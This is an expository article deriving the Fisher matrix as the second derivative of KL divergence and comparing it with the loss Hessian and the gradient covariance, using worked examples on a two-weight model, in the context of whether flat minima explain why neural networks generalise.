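# Fisher information as the curvature of KL divergence, and flatness as an explanation of generalisation in neural networks

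## What do Fisher information, KL divergence and flatness measure?

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities depend on its parameters. For a model with many parameters, it is a matrix. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The Fisher matrix gives the curvature of the KL divergence between a model's distributions before and after a small change to its parameters. This curvature is how quickly the divergence bends upwards from zero.

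Machine-learning researchers use this relation to describe how flat or sharp a trained neural network is. A network is flat if small changes to its weights barely alter its loss or predictions, and sharp if such changes have a large effect. Many researchers have proposed that flat networks do better on new data than sharp ones, and that this helps explain why neural networks generalise.

### Networks, log loss and the generalisation gap

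A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. Training adjusts θ, the list of all these weights and constants. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

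*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) treats a network as a conditional probability distribution p(y|x;θ), which gives the probability of output y when the input is x and the weights are θ. This model distribution covers only the outputs, because the network does not learn the distribution of its inputs.

The usual training objective is the log loss. For an input x with correct label y, it equals −log p(y|x;θ), where log is the natural logarithm. The loss on an example is 0.105 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.605 at 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training lowers the average loss over the training examples.

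A network in use should have a low average loss on new examples from the same source as its training data. The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. A network that has fitted accidents of its training examples can have a training loss near zero and a large gap. A large network usually has many settings of the weights with about the same low training loss, and these can perform quite differently on new data, so the training loss is not enough to choose among them. Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, describe the shape of the loss around each setting as one of the best-known heuristics for making this choice, in which a flat loss is a good sign.

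### KL divergence, the score and the Fisher matrix

Suppose outcomes follow a distribution p, and someone predicts them with a distribution q. The KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. It equals the average extra log loss that the forecaster incurs by using q instead of p. Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. A forecaster who knows this has an average log loss of 0.325 per toss. One who believes the coin to be fair has a loss of 0.693, and the difference, 0.368, is the KL divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is never negative. It is also not symmetric: if the coin is fair and the forecaster believes in 0.9, the extra loss is 0.511.

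Martens shows that minimising the average log loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the training data to the model distribution. For flatness, the relevant KL divergence is between the predictions of a network and those of a slightly altered copy. If δ is a small change to the weights θ, this divergence is KL(p(y|x;θ)‖p(y|x;θ+δ)), averaged over inputs x. It does not depend on the correct labels, so it measures how far the predictions move, whether or not they were right.

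The remaining ingredient is the score, the gradient of log p(y|x;θ) with respect to the weights. It is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the log probability of y changes as that weight changes. The Fisher matrix F is the average outer product of the score with itself:

F = average of s sᵀ, where s = ∇ log p(y|x;θ).

The entry in row i and column j is therefore the average product of the score's i-th and j-th entries, and each diagonal entry is the average square of the score's entry for one weight. The average is over inputs x and, for each input, over outputs y drawn from the model's predictions, so computing F requires a set of inputs but no labels. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the same definition, describing the Fisher matrix as the covariance of the log-loss gradients when the outcomes follow the model's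 distribution.

F equals the second derivative of the KL divergence, and this connects the matrix to flatness. The equality is a theorem, since the definition above doesn't involve a second derivative.

### Curvature, and what makes a minimum flat

For a function of one variable, the second derivative measures curvature. A loss that depends on n weights has a second derivative for every pair of weights, and these form an n × n matrix called the Hessian, H. For a small change δ in the weights,

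loss(θ+δ) ≈ loss(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the last term decides how much the loss rises. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, motivates the interest in flatness in just this way: near a stationary solution, where the gradient vanishes, curvature controls the leading response to small changes in the parameters.

Eigenvectors and eigenvalues break this response into separate directions. An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so that Hv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A step of length ε along v, starting from a minimum, raises the loss by about ½λε². A step of length 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 if λ = 100, but by only about 0.005 if λ = 1. A Hessian has n such directions, all at right angles to one another, and a trained network's loss can rise steeply along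 some and stay almost level along others. The Fisher matrix's eigenvectors and eigenvalues describe changes in the predictions instead of the loss.

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights in any direction don't raise the training loss much. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses the term "flat minima hypothesis" for the claim that such minima generalise better. To explain why trained networks generalise, the paper also assumes that gradient descent tends to end up in minima that occupy a large volume of weight space, which are the flat ones. If training seldom reached flat minima, the hypothesis would explain little about ordinary networks even if it were true.

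Flatness of the loss and flatness of the predictions are different properties. Suppose a network gives the correct labels of its two training examples probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and a change to the weights swaps these to 0.7 and 0.8. The average log loss stays the same, but both predictions have changed, so the KL divergence between the old network and the new one is above zero. The loss depends on the labels, and its changes on different examples can cancel out, but every changed prediction adds to the KL divergence. If a change to the weights leaves every prediction on the training inputs the same, the training loss also stays the same.

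### Where the idea came from

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave flat minima their name. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, their 1994 conference paper, set out the method and defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which every setting of the weights has a similarly small error. They wanted such a minimum because weights in the region need little precision, so a short description suffices for the whole network. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had pursued a related aim in 1993. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's article "Flat minima" appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* in 1997.

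The algorithm searches for weights at the centre of a large box, where the length of each side is how far one weight can move while the error stays tolerable. In one experiment, networks learned to classify noisy points from 200 examples. The noise made an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten conventionally trained networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this limit. Ten networks trained for flatness from the same starting weights were at most 0.25 points above it. The networks were tiny, and the method also switched off unneeded units, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from flatness and how much from using a smaller network.

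Both senses of flatness were present from the start. The 1994 definition is based on error, but the algorithm is derived from the condition that one can perturb the weights without significantly changing the network's outputs. A few years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Nonlinear ICA Through Low-Complexity Autoencoders* included both conditions in its description of a flat minimum, as a region where the error is tolerably small and perturbing the weights does not greatly affect the output.

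The idea returned to prominence in deep learning in 2016, through a practical problem. Training computes each step from a batch of examples, and larger batches make it easier to spread the work over many processors. Practitioners had noticed, however, that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was similar in most cases. Test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. (They call this drop the "generalization gap", which is not the difference between test and training loss defined above.)

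To measure sharpness, Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around the trained weights for the highest loss they could find, and recorded the relative rise. The rise was roughly ten to two hundred times as great with large batches as with small ones. For the deeper of two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, larger batches raised the sharpness score from 12.8 to 421.8 and lowered test accuracy from 63.1% to 57.8%. They concluded that large batches lead to sharp minima and that sharp minima generalise less well. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because batch size affected both sharpness and accuracy. Some of their remedies, such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), recovered part of the lost accuracy even though the minima stayed relatively sharp.

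Some researchers then tried to exploit flatness, notably through sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a 2021 training method that seeks weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Others questioned whether flatness was meaningful, after Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that one can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. The dispute is still open. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that common techniques for improving generalisation, including SAM, often led to both sharper minima and better test performance. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flat minima can generalise poorly even in convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys.

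### Fisher information as a measure of flatness

The Fisher matrix is one way to measure flatness. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, call it "a natural choice for calculating the flatness of different hypotheses". They choose it because training usually follows the gradient of the log loss rather than of the raw outputs, and the Fisher matrix describes how the probabilities used to compute that loss change with the weights. They identify the matrix with the curvature of KL divergence and conclude that predictions change sharply along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and little along those with small ones.

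The same change in a classifier's raw output can change the predicted probability by very different amounts. With two classes, moving the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, but moving it from 10 to 11 raises the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.99998. Lou and colleagues give this saturation as a reason why the flatness of the raw outputs may be an inadequate guide to the flatness of the loss. They describe flatness as related to good generalisation, but not as the only factor.

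In learning theory, a hypothesis is a candidate rule for turning inputs into predictions, and learning means picking one from a class of candidates. Holland and Nakatani use the term this way when they say that the possible weights parameterise the hypothesis class. Lou and colleagues also use it this way here, although elsewhere in the same paper they use it to mean a scientific conjecture. They evaluate the Fisher matrix at a particular θ, so for them comparing the flatness of different hypotheses means comparing different settings of the weights, such as the end points of two training runs. "Hypothesis" can also mean the function that the weights compute. The distinction is usually harmless, but it matters for flatness because different weights can compute the same function.

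### A model with two weights

A very small model shows this. It has two weights, a and b, no input, and an output y that is either 0 or 1:

p(y=1) = σ(ab), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. One can think of the model as a network with a single hidden unit. It multiplies a constant input of 1 by weight a, then by weight b, and applies σ to the product. The product is 1 both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1, so in both cases the model gives y = 1 a probability of σ(1) = 0.731. If 73.1% of the observed outcomes are 1, both settings minimise the log loss, as does every other pair with ab = 1. All these pairs have the same training loss and the same loss on new data, and hence the same generalisation gap.

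The two settings are different weights for the same function, but the second is far more sensitive to changes in b. Adding 0.1 to b at the first setting raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.750. At the second setting, the same addition doubles b and raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881.

This raises three questions. Under what conditions is the Fisher matrix exactly the curvature of KL divergence? What do its eigenvalues mean if two sets of weights that make identical predictions can respond so differently? Does flatness explain why some trained networks generalise better than others, or does it only accompany good generalisation in some experiments?

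## Why is the Fisher matrix the second derivative of KL divergence?

The proof needs little more than a Taylor expansion and the fact that probabilities add up to one. Pascanu and Bengio (2013) work through it in *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks* for natural gradient descent, a training method that measures a step by how much it changes the predictions rather than the weights.

### The derivation

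Fix one input x and write p_θ(y) for p(y|x;θ). The divergence between the network and its slightly altered copy is

KL(p_θ‖p_θ+δ) = E[ log p_θ(y) − log p_θ+δ(y) ],

where E is the average over outputs y drawn from p_θ. Expanding the second logarithm in powers of δ gives

log p_θ+δ(y) = log p_θ(y) + sᵀδ + ½ δᵀMδ + third-order terms.

Here s is the score and M is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_θ(y) with respect to the weights. Both depend on y. Substituting this into the divergence gives

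KL(p_θ‖p_θ+δ) = −E[s]ᵀδ − ½ δᵀE[M]δ + third-order terms.

There is no constant term, because log p_θ(y) cancels.

The linear term is also zero. The score is ∇p/p, and averaging it over p cancels the denominator:

E[s] = Σ p · (∇p/p) = Σ ∇p = ∇ Σ p = ∇1 = 0.

In words, a change that makes some outputs more probable must make others less probable by the same total amount.

For the quadratic term, differentiate ∇p/p once more. The quotient rule gives

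M = ∇²p/p − s sᵀ.

The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, since Σ ∇²p = ∇²1 = 0. What remains is −E[M] = E[s sᵀ], which is the Fisher matrix for this input. Averaging over inputs then gives

average KL = ½ δᵀFδ + third-order terms,

so F is the matrix of second derivatives of the average divergence. The formula also shows that the curvature can't be negative: δᵀFδ is the average of (sᵀδ)², and no square is below zero. This fits with KL divergence having its minimum at δ = 0.

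The matrices −M and s sᵀ are equal only on average, as the two-weight model shows. At a = b = 1, minus the second derivative of log p with respect to a is 0.197 for both outcomes. The squared score for a is 0.072 if y = 1 and 0.534 if y = 0. Weighted by the model's probabilities for these outcomes, 0.731 and 0.269, the squared scores average to 0.197. The average would generally differ if the labels came from any other source, so F is defined using labels drawn from the model.

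### Conditions

The expansion requires log p to be smooth in the weights. The other steps require that the set of possible outputs does not depend on the weights, and that we can swap the derivative with the sum over outputs (or the integral, if outputs are continuous). A softmax classifier with smooth activation functions meets these conditions. We can swap the derivative and the sum because there are finitely many classes, and the set of possible outputs is fixed because softmax gives every class a positive probability for any weights.

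Ganev's *Notes on Kullback–Leibler Divergence and Fisher Information* assumes, among other things, that the set of possible outputs doesn't change with the parameters. A uniform distribution between 0 and θ violates this assumption because its range depends on θ. The density is 1/θ, so the score is −1/θ for every outcome and its average is not zero. Raising θ by a small δ gives a divergence of log((θ+δ)/θ), or about δ/θ, which grows linearly rather than quadratically. Lowering θ makes the divergence infinite, because the altered model gives zero probability to outcomes that still occur. The two formulas for F also give opposite signs, since the average squared score is 1/θ² and minus the average second derivative of the log density is −1/θ².

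Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and so have a kink at zero. The derivation still holds away from the kinks. But a parameter step that takes a unit across its kink on some input can change the predictions in a way that F at the starting point doesn't capture.

### The factor of ½ and the choice of divergence

The second derivative is with respect to δ, at δ = 0, with θ held fixed. Lou and colleagues instead write it with respect to θ. Taken literally, that expression would always be zero, because the two distributions are the same at every θ when δ = 0.

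The factor of ½ is also easy to omit, and Ganev's general Taylor formula leaves it out. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) accounts for it by defining the distance between two nearby settings of the weights as the square root of twice the KL divergence. Omitting the ½ doubles any predicted divergence but does not affect comparisons between networks.

KL divergence is not symmetric, but Martens notes that swapping the two distributions leaves the second-order term unchanged, so the two directions differ only in third-order and higher terms.

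The result also doesn't depend much on choosing KL. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of q from p is Σ p f(q/p), and f(t) = t log t gives KL(q‖p). Let q be the altered distribution p_θ+δ, and write q/p as 1 + u, where u is about sᵀδ. The linear term in the expansion of f is proportional to Σ p u = Σ (q − p) = 0, and the quadratic term is ½ f″(1) E[u²]. Every f-divergence with a smooth f therefore has curvature f″(1) · F. The constant f″(1) is 1 for KL, 2 for the chi-squared divergence Σ (q−p)²/p, and ¼ for the squared Hellinger distance ½ Σ (√q − √p)². Total variation, ½ Σ |q − p|, is an exception because its f has a kink at 1. Switching between smooth divergences only rescales F, so it can't change which of two networks is flatter.

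### A numerical check

In the two-weight model the score is (y − p) times the vector (b, a), where p is the probability of y = 1. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), which is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 at a = b = 1. Hence

F = 0.197 × [[1, 1], [1, 1]].

The table compares ½ δᵀFδ with the exact divergence for four steps from this point.

| Length and direction of step | KL(p_θ‖p_θ+δ) | KL(p_θ+δ‖p_θ) | ½ δᵀFδ |
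|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 along (1, 1)/√2 | 0.000503 | 0.000498 | 0.000492 |
| 0.1 along (1, 1)/√2 | 0.00206 | 0.00201 | 0.00197 |
| 1 along (1, 1)/√2 | 0.254 | 0.162 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 along (1, −1)/√2 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000025 | 0 |

Raising both weights together by a total distance of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00206, about 5% above the prediction. Halving the step reduces the error to about 2.4%. For a step of length 1, the approximation is poor, and the two directions of KL no longer give similar values.

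In the last row, raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the product ab unchanged to first order, so F predicts no divergence. But the product falls from 1 to 0.995, and the exact divergence is about 0.0000025. Along this direction the divergence grows as the fourth power of the step, so halving the step divides it by about sixteen. A zero value of δᵀFδ therefore means only that the predictions don't change to first order.

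### Which inputs to average over

For a network with inputs, F is an average over x as well as y, so it depends on the distribution of x. Ideally, this is the distribution of inputs the network will receive in use. Martens notes that this distribution is often unavailable or too hard to integrate over, in which case the average is taken over the training inputs instead. Pascanu and Bengio leave the choice open and suggest that one might favour some types of input to make the measure more sensitive to them. F doesn't require correct labels, so it can be estimated from unlabelled data. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, used a separate unlabelled dataset to estimate how far small weight changes could move a network's predictions.

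The choice of inputs can change F greatly. Suppose the two-weight model takes an input x, so that p(y=1|x) = σ(abx). At a = b = 1, the number in front of the matrix becomes the average of x²p(1 − p). It is 0 if every input is 0, because the prediction is then 0.5 whatever the weights are. It is 0.197 if every input is 1, but only 0.0045 if every input is 10, because the logistic function saturates. With the same weights, F is thus more than forty times as large for inputs of 1 as for inputs of 10. A network that is very confident on its training inputs can therefore have a small F there and still make predictions on new inputs that depend strongly on its weights.

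Kim and colleagues use "empirical FIM" for F averaged over the training inputs, with labels still drawn from the model, but "empirical Fisher" more often refers to the gradient covariance C, which uses the true labels. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) points out that the names of these matrices differ between fields.

### The form used in computation

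Weights affect the probabilities only through the network's outputs, and this splits F into two simpler parts. Let z be the vector of logits for an input, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of logit i with respect to weight j. For softmax, the gradient of log p(y|x;θ) with respect to the logits is e_y − p, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule the score is Jᵀ(e_y − p). Averaging its outer product over y gives

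F = E[JᵀΣJ], with Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where the average is over inputs, Σ is here the name of a matrix and not a summation sign, and diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal.

J turns a small change δ in the weights into a change Jδ in the logits, and Σ turns that into a change in the predictions. δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit changes across classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities and averaged over inputs. Adding the same number to every logit gives zero variance, as it should, because it doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for one input are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a change in the weights raises only the first logit, by 0.1. The relevant entry of Σ is 0.7 − 0.7² = 0.21, so the approximate KL divergence is ½ × 0.21 × 0.1² = 0.00105. The exact value is 0.00104.

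Pascanu and Bengio write the softmax case with the Jacobian of the probabilities instead of the Jacobian of the logits. The middle matrix is then diag(1/p), and F is the same. Combining one version's Jacobian with the other's middle matrix gives the wrong F.

A network that predicts a continuous quantity usually treats its output f(x;θ) as the mean of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance β². The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is exactly the squared distance between their means divided by 2β². Its second derivative at δ = 0 gives

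F = E[JᵀJ] / β².

The formula in Pascanu and Bengio multiplies by β² where it should divide by β². Noisier outputs make two predictions harder to tell apart, so F must fall as the variance β² rises. With β = 1, the log loss is half the squared error plus a constant, and F = E[JᵀJ].

This form also makes F usable in large networks. With a million weights, F has a trillion entries, usually too many to compute and store, but methods that need only the product Fδ can avoid building F. Martens describes computing Jδ with a linearised forward pass, multiplying the result by the small matrix Σ, and then applying Jᵀ with an ordinary backward pass.

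### Changing coordinates

The same family of distributions can have different parameters. Suppose the weights θ are a smooth, invertible function of some new parameters γ, and let A be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to γ. A small step ε in γ moves θ by about Aε. The two distributions are the same in either description, and so is the divergence between them. It follows that

F_γ = Aᵀ F_θ A.

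For a coin that lands heads with probability p = 0.731, the Fisher information with respect to the logit is p(1 − p) = 0.197. If we use p as the parameter instead, A is the derivative of the logit with respect to p, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) = 5.09. The rule then gives a Fisher information of 5.09² × 0.197 = 5.09. A change of 0.01 in p corresponds to a change of about 0.0509 in the logit, and both give a predicted divergence of 0.000254. Changing coordinates therefore changes the entries of F but not the divergence it predicts for a given small change in the distribution.

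Martens shows that the gradient covariance C follows the same rule as F, but the Hessian of the loss generally does so only where the gradient is zero or the change of coordinates is linear.

### Chentsov's theorem

Nikolai Chentsov proved in 1972 that Fisher information is, in a precise sense, the only natural way to measure small changes in a distribution. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) describes the defining property, with the qualification "in some sense", as invariance to reparametrisation. That can't be the whole condition, because, as *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) explains, every Riemannian metric transforms correctly under new coordinates. (A Riemannian metric is a rule that assigns a squared length to each small change at each point, and varies smoothly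 from point to point.)

Chentsov's condition concerns outcomes, not parameters. The coin with a 0.731 chance of heads has two outcomes. If someone flips a second, fair coin after every head and records the result, there are three, with probabilities 0.3655, 0.3655 and 0.269. The second flip carries no information about the first coin's bias, so it should not affect a sensible measure of change. Under the Fisher metric, a small change u in the probabilities p has squared length Σ u²/p. Raising the first coin's probability of heads by 0.01 gives 0.000509 with either two or three outcomes. The ordinary squared length, Σ u², falls from 0.0002 to 0.00015 when the second flip is added.

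The theorem says that, for distributions over any finite number of outcomes, the Fisher metric is the only one, up to a constant factor, whose squared length is unchanged by every such splitting. The proof starts at the uniform distribution, where symmetry among the outcomes means the squared length must be a multiple of Σ u². Splitting uniform distributions evenly determines how this multiple depends on the number of outcomes. A distribution such as (2/3, 1/3) becomes uniform when the first outcome is split into two equal parts, which determines the metric there too. The same argument works for all rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) proves a related version in which the squared length may shrink, but never grow, when outcomes pass through a noisy process.

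The theorem leaves the constant factor open, so it doesn't determine whether to include the ½. It also needs further assumptions when outcomes are continuous. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) compares several versions, including one that requires invariance under every smooth, invertible relabelling of the outcomes. It argues that some versions' requirements are too strong for exponential families, which include the Gaussian distributions.

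Chentsov's theorem is more seriously limited for neural networks because they model p(y|x), a separate distribution for each input. Lebanon (2012), in *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry*, observes that the theorem does not apply to such models and derives an extended version from additional axioms. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) shows that the choice of axioms matters, because no metric is invariant under the full range of embeddings of conditional models. For a classifier, Chentsov's original argument supports using Σ u²/p at each input separately, but does not determine how to weight the inputs.

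The theorem also concerns changes in distributions, not in weights. The steps in the table have Euclidean length 0.1 in a and b, but nothing about the distributions favours Euclidean length over other ways of measuring a step.

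## Is the Fisher matrix the curvature of the training loss?

F is the curvature of the KL divergence, whereas the curvature of the training loss is the Hessian H. Papers on flatness often treat the two matrices as interchangeable, but they are equal only under certain conditions. Lou and colleagues, for example, write that the Hessian equals the Fisher information in maximum-likelihood estimation, which for a network means training on the log loss. This equality requires further assumptions about the network or its errors.

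### Splitting the Hessian

The gradient of the log loss on one example is minus the score. The gradient equals Jᵀ(p − e_y), where J is again the Jacobian of the logits z. The vector p − e_y contains the prediction errors, which are the predicted probabilities of the classes, with 1 subtracted for the correct class.

Both J and the errors change with the weights, so differentiating again gives two terms. The change in the errors contributes Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. This doesn't contain the label, and its average over the training inputs is F. The change in J contributes the errors multiplied by the second derivatives of the logits. Therefore

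H = F + average of Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k,

where the sum runs over the classes, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ∇²z_k is the matrix of second derivatives of logit k with respect to the weights. F has no negative eigenvalues, but the errors can have either sign, so H can have negative ones.

The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix is the part of the Hessian that remains when one drops the curvature of the network's outputs. Martens shows that it equals F when the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family of distributions. This condition holds for softmax classifiers and for Gaussian regression with a fixed variance. Tom Heskes showed the equality for squared error in 2000, and statisticians already knew of the connection from a fitting method called Fisher scoring.

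The equality can fail for other outputs. If a network predicts both the mean and the log variance of a Gaussian, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to these outputs depend on the label. When the predicted mean is 0, the predicted variance is 1 and the label is 2, the matrix of second derivatives is [[1, 2], [2, 2]], which has a negative eigenvalue. The Fisher matrix for the same outputs is [[1, 0], [0, ½]] whatever the label.

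### When F and H agree

If the logits are linear in the weights, their second derivatives are zero and H = F for any labels. Logistic regression meets this condition, and so does a deep network if only the last layer's weights vary. Martens extends the result to all ReLU networks, arguing that each unit is linear on either side of its kink. But that argument works only for one layer at a time, because a network multiplies weights in different layers together. In the two-weight model, for example, the logit ab is linear in a and in b separately, but its mixed second derivative is 1.

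H is also close to F when the errors are small. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* bounds the difference by the total size of the errors times the maximum curvature of the outputs. (The published inequality squares the difference, but the proof supports only the unsquared version.) In regression with squared error, F doesn't depend on the errors, so H approaches F as the network fits its data.

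The second term also disappears when the errors for each input average to zero. This happens if the model is correct, meaning that for every input the labels occur with exactly the predicted probabilities. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) describes the same agreement between the Fisher matrix and the curvature of the training loss for regression at the weights that generated the data, with or without Gaussian noise. With noise and a finite training set, the agreement is only approximate because the sampled errors don't cancel exactly.

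Calibration is a weaker condition than correctness. A calibrated model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies across all inputs that receive the same prediction, but not necessarily for each input. Suppose a two-class model gives both inputs A and B a probability of 0.8, while the true probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. If the inputs are equally common, the model is calibrated. Its average errors are −0.1 on A and +0.1 on B, so the second term is 0.05(K_B − K_A), where K_A and K_B are the logit's second-derivative matrices at A and B. This term is zero only if K_A and K_B are equal.

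Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) therefore add further conditions in *Flatness After All?*. They prove that F, H and the gradient covariance C are all equal if the model is calibrated, its outputs are natural parameters of an exponential family, and two conditions hold across examples. The first is that the errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. The second is that the label variances the model predicts, and the products of the errors, are uncorrelated with the first derivatives. Their measurements on small image classifiers suggest that the second condition holds approximately.

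### The gradient covariance

C is the average outer product of the log-loss gradient with itself, computed with the true labels. Such an average equals the average second derivative when the labels are drawn from the model, but generally not when they are the true labels, so C need not describe the curvature of anything.

*On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2020) treats the Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H as curvature matrices and C as a noise matrix. C equals the covariance of the gradients across examples plus ggᵀ, where g is the average gradient. At a minimum g is zero, so C measures only how much the gradient varies between examples. C and H play different roles in a classical formula for the generalisation gap, so confusing them can distort conclusions about generalisation.

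Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has one weight, the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. F and H are both 1. If the data have a variance of 9, C is 9 at the best-fitting mean, and collecting more data doesn't bring it closer to 1. With only one data point, the best-fitting mean equals that point, so C is 0, but F and H are still 1.

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation* gives two conditions for C to approach F at a minimum. The model must be able to represent the true distribution of labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to recover it. Large networks often fail the second condition because they can fit their training labels almost perfectly, which makes the gradient for each example nearly zero. High accuracy does not show that C is close to F. In the paper's logistic-regression experiment, the correctly specified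 model classified 73% of examples correctly and C closely matched F. Two misspecified models reached at least 85%, but C badly misrepresented the curvature even at the minimum.

C satisfies the formal definition of a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix if we treat the probability of the correct label, rather than the logits, as the network's output. This is one argument for using C as a curvature matrix. But it requires dropping the curvature of that output, which is hard to justify because the dropped term is that curvature multiplied by the derivative of −log p. This derivative is never zero, so the term need not disappear even when the model fits every example.

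Thomas and colleagues prove that the squared differences between the matrices F, H and C are at most a constant times the chi-squared divergence between the true labels and the predictions, provided certain second moments are bounded. They add that this divergence tracks the loss poorly, because a single outcome to which the model assigns very low probability can dominate the divergence. If 90% of labels are 1 and the model's probability for 1 changes from 0.731 to 0.993, the average log loss rises from 0.413 to 0.507, while the chi-squared divergence rises ninefold, from 0.145 to 1.31.

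In networks trained on standard datasets, Thomas and colleagues found that the matrices were closely aligned but differed in scale. C may therefore be a reasonable guide to which directions are sharp, but a poor guide to how sharp they are. Shoham and colleagues interpret the scale factor between C and F as the ratio of a classifier's squared error to the uncertainty in its predictions, a ratio that equals 1 for a calibrated model.

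### Comparing the three matrices

| Matrix | Source of labels | What is averaged | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | The model's predictions | Outer products of gradients, or second derivatives of the loss (both give F) | How sharply the predictions change with the weights |
| H | The data | Second derivatives of the loss | How sharply the training loss curves |
| C | The data | Outer products of gradients | How much gradients vary between examples, plus the average gradient's outer product |

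F, H and C are equal if the model is correct and the averages cover the whole population of labels. If the logits are linear in the weights, F and H are equal for any labels, but C can still differ.

"Empirical Fisher" usually refers to C, but Lou and colleagues use "empirical fisher information", and Karakida and colleagues "empirical FIM", for F averaged over the training inputs. This follows the practice in statistics, where "empirical" refers to the sampled inputs. Some machine-learning papers call C the Fisher matrix. Thomas and colleagues avoid the term "empirical Fisher" because C doesn't generally approximate F. Readers have to check whether a paper's labels come from the model or from the data to tell which matrix it uses.

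In the two-weight model, suppose 90% of the labels are 1. The errors then average p − 0.9, and the split of the Hessian becomes

H = p(1 − p) [[b², ab], [ab, a²]] + (p − 0.9) [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

At a = b = 1, the average error is 0.731 − 0.9 = −0.169. The second term lowers the curvature by 0.169 along (1, 1), where both weights rise together, and raises it by the same amount along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. The table gives the eigenvalues at this point and two others, with the value for (1, 1) first.

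| Weights | Predicted probability of 1 | F | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 1 | 0.731 | 0.393, 0 | 0.224, 0.169 | 0.237, 0 |
| a = b = 1.482 | 0.900 | 0.396, 0 | 0.396, 0 | 0.396, 0 |
| a = b = √5 | 0.993 | 0.066, 0 | 0.160, −0.093 | 0.987, 0 |

The matrices differ at a = b = 1 because this point is not a minimum of the loss. At a = b = 1.482, which is a minimum, the predicted probability equals the label frequency and all three matrices are equal. At a = b = √5, the model is overconfident, F is small, C is about fifteen times as large as F, and H has a negative eigenvalue.

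Training can nonetheless end at a point like a = b = 1. Many networks train with weight decay, which adds a penalty of ½λ times the sum of the squared weights. With λ = 0.169, the penalised loss has a minimum at a = b = 1. The log loss alone still slopes downwards there, so F, H and C are as different as before. Stopping training early can also leave the weights at a point where the log loss still slopes downwards.

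In networks with inputs, H can differ from F even at a true minimum of the log loss. A zero gradient means the errors average to zero when weighted by the first derivatives of the logits. H equals F only if the errors also average to zero when weighted by the second derivatives.

### How confidence shrinks F

For two classes, each input's contribution to F contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. With more classes, every entry of diag(p) − ppᵀ also approaches zero as one class's probability approaches 1. Lou and colleagues note that this factor approaches zero as a classifier's training converges.

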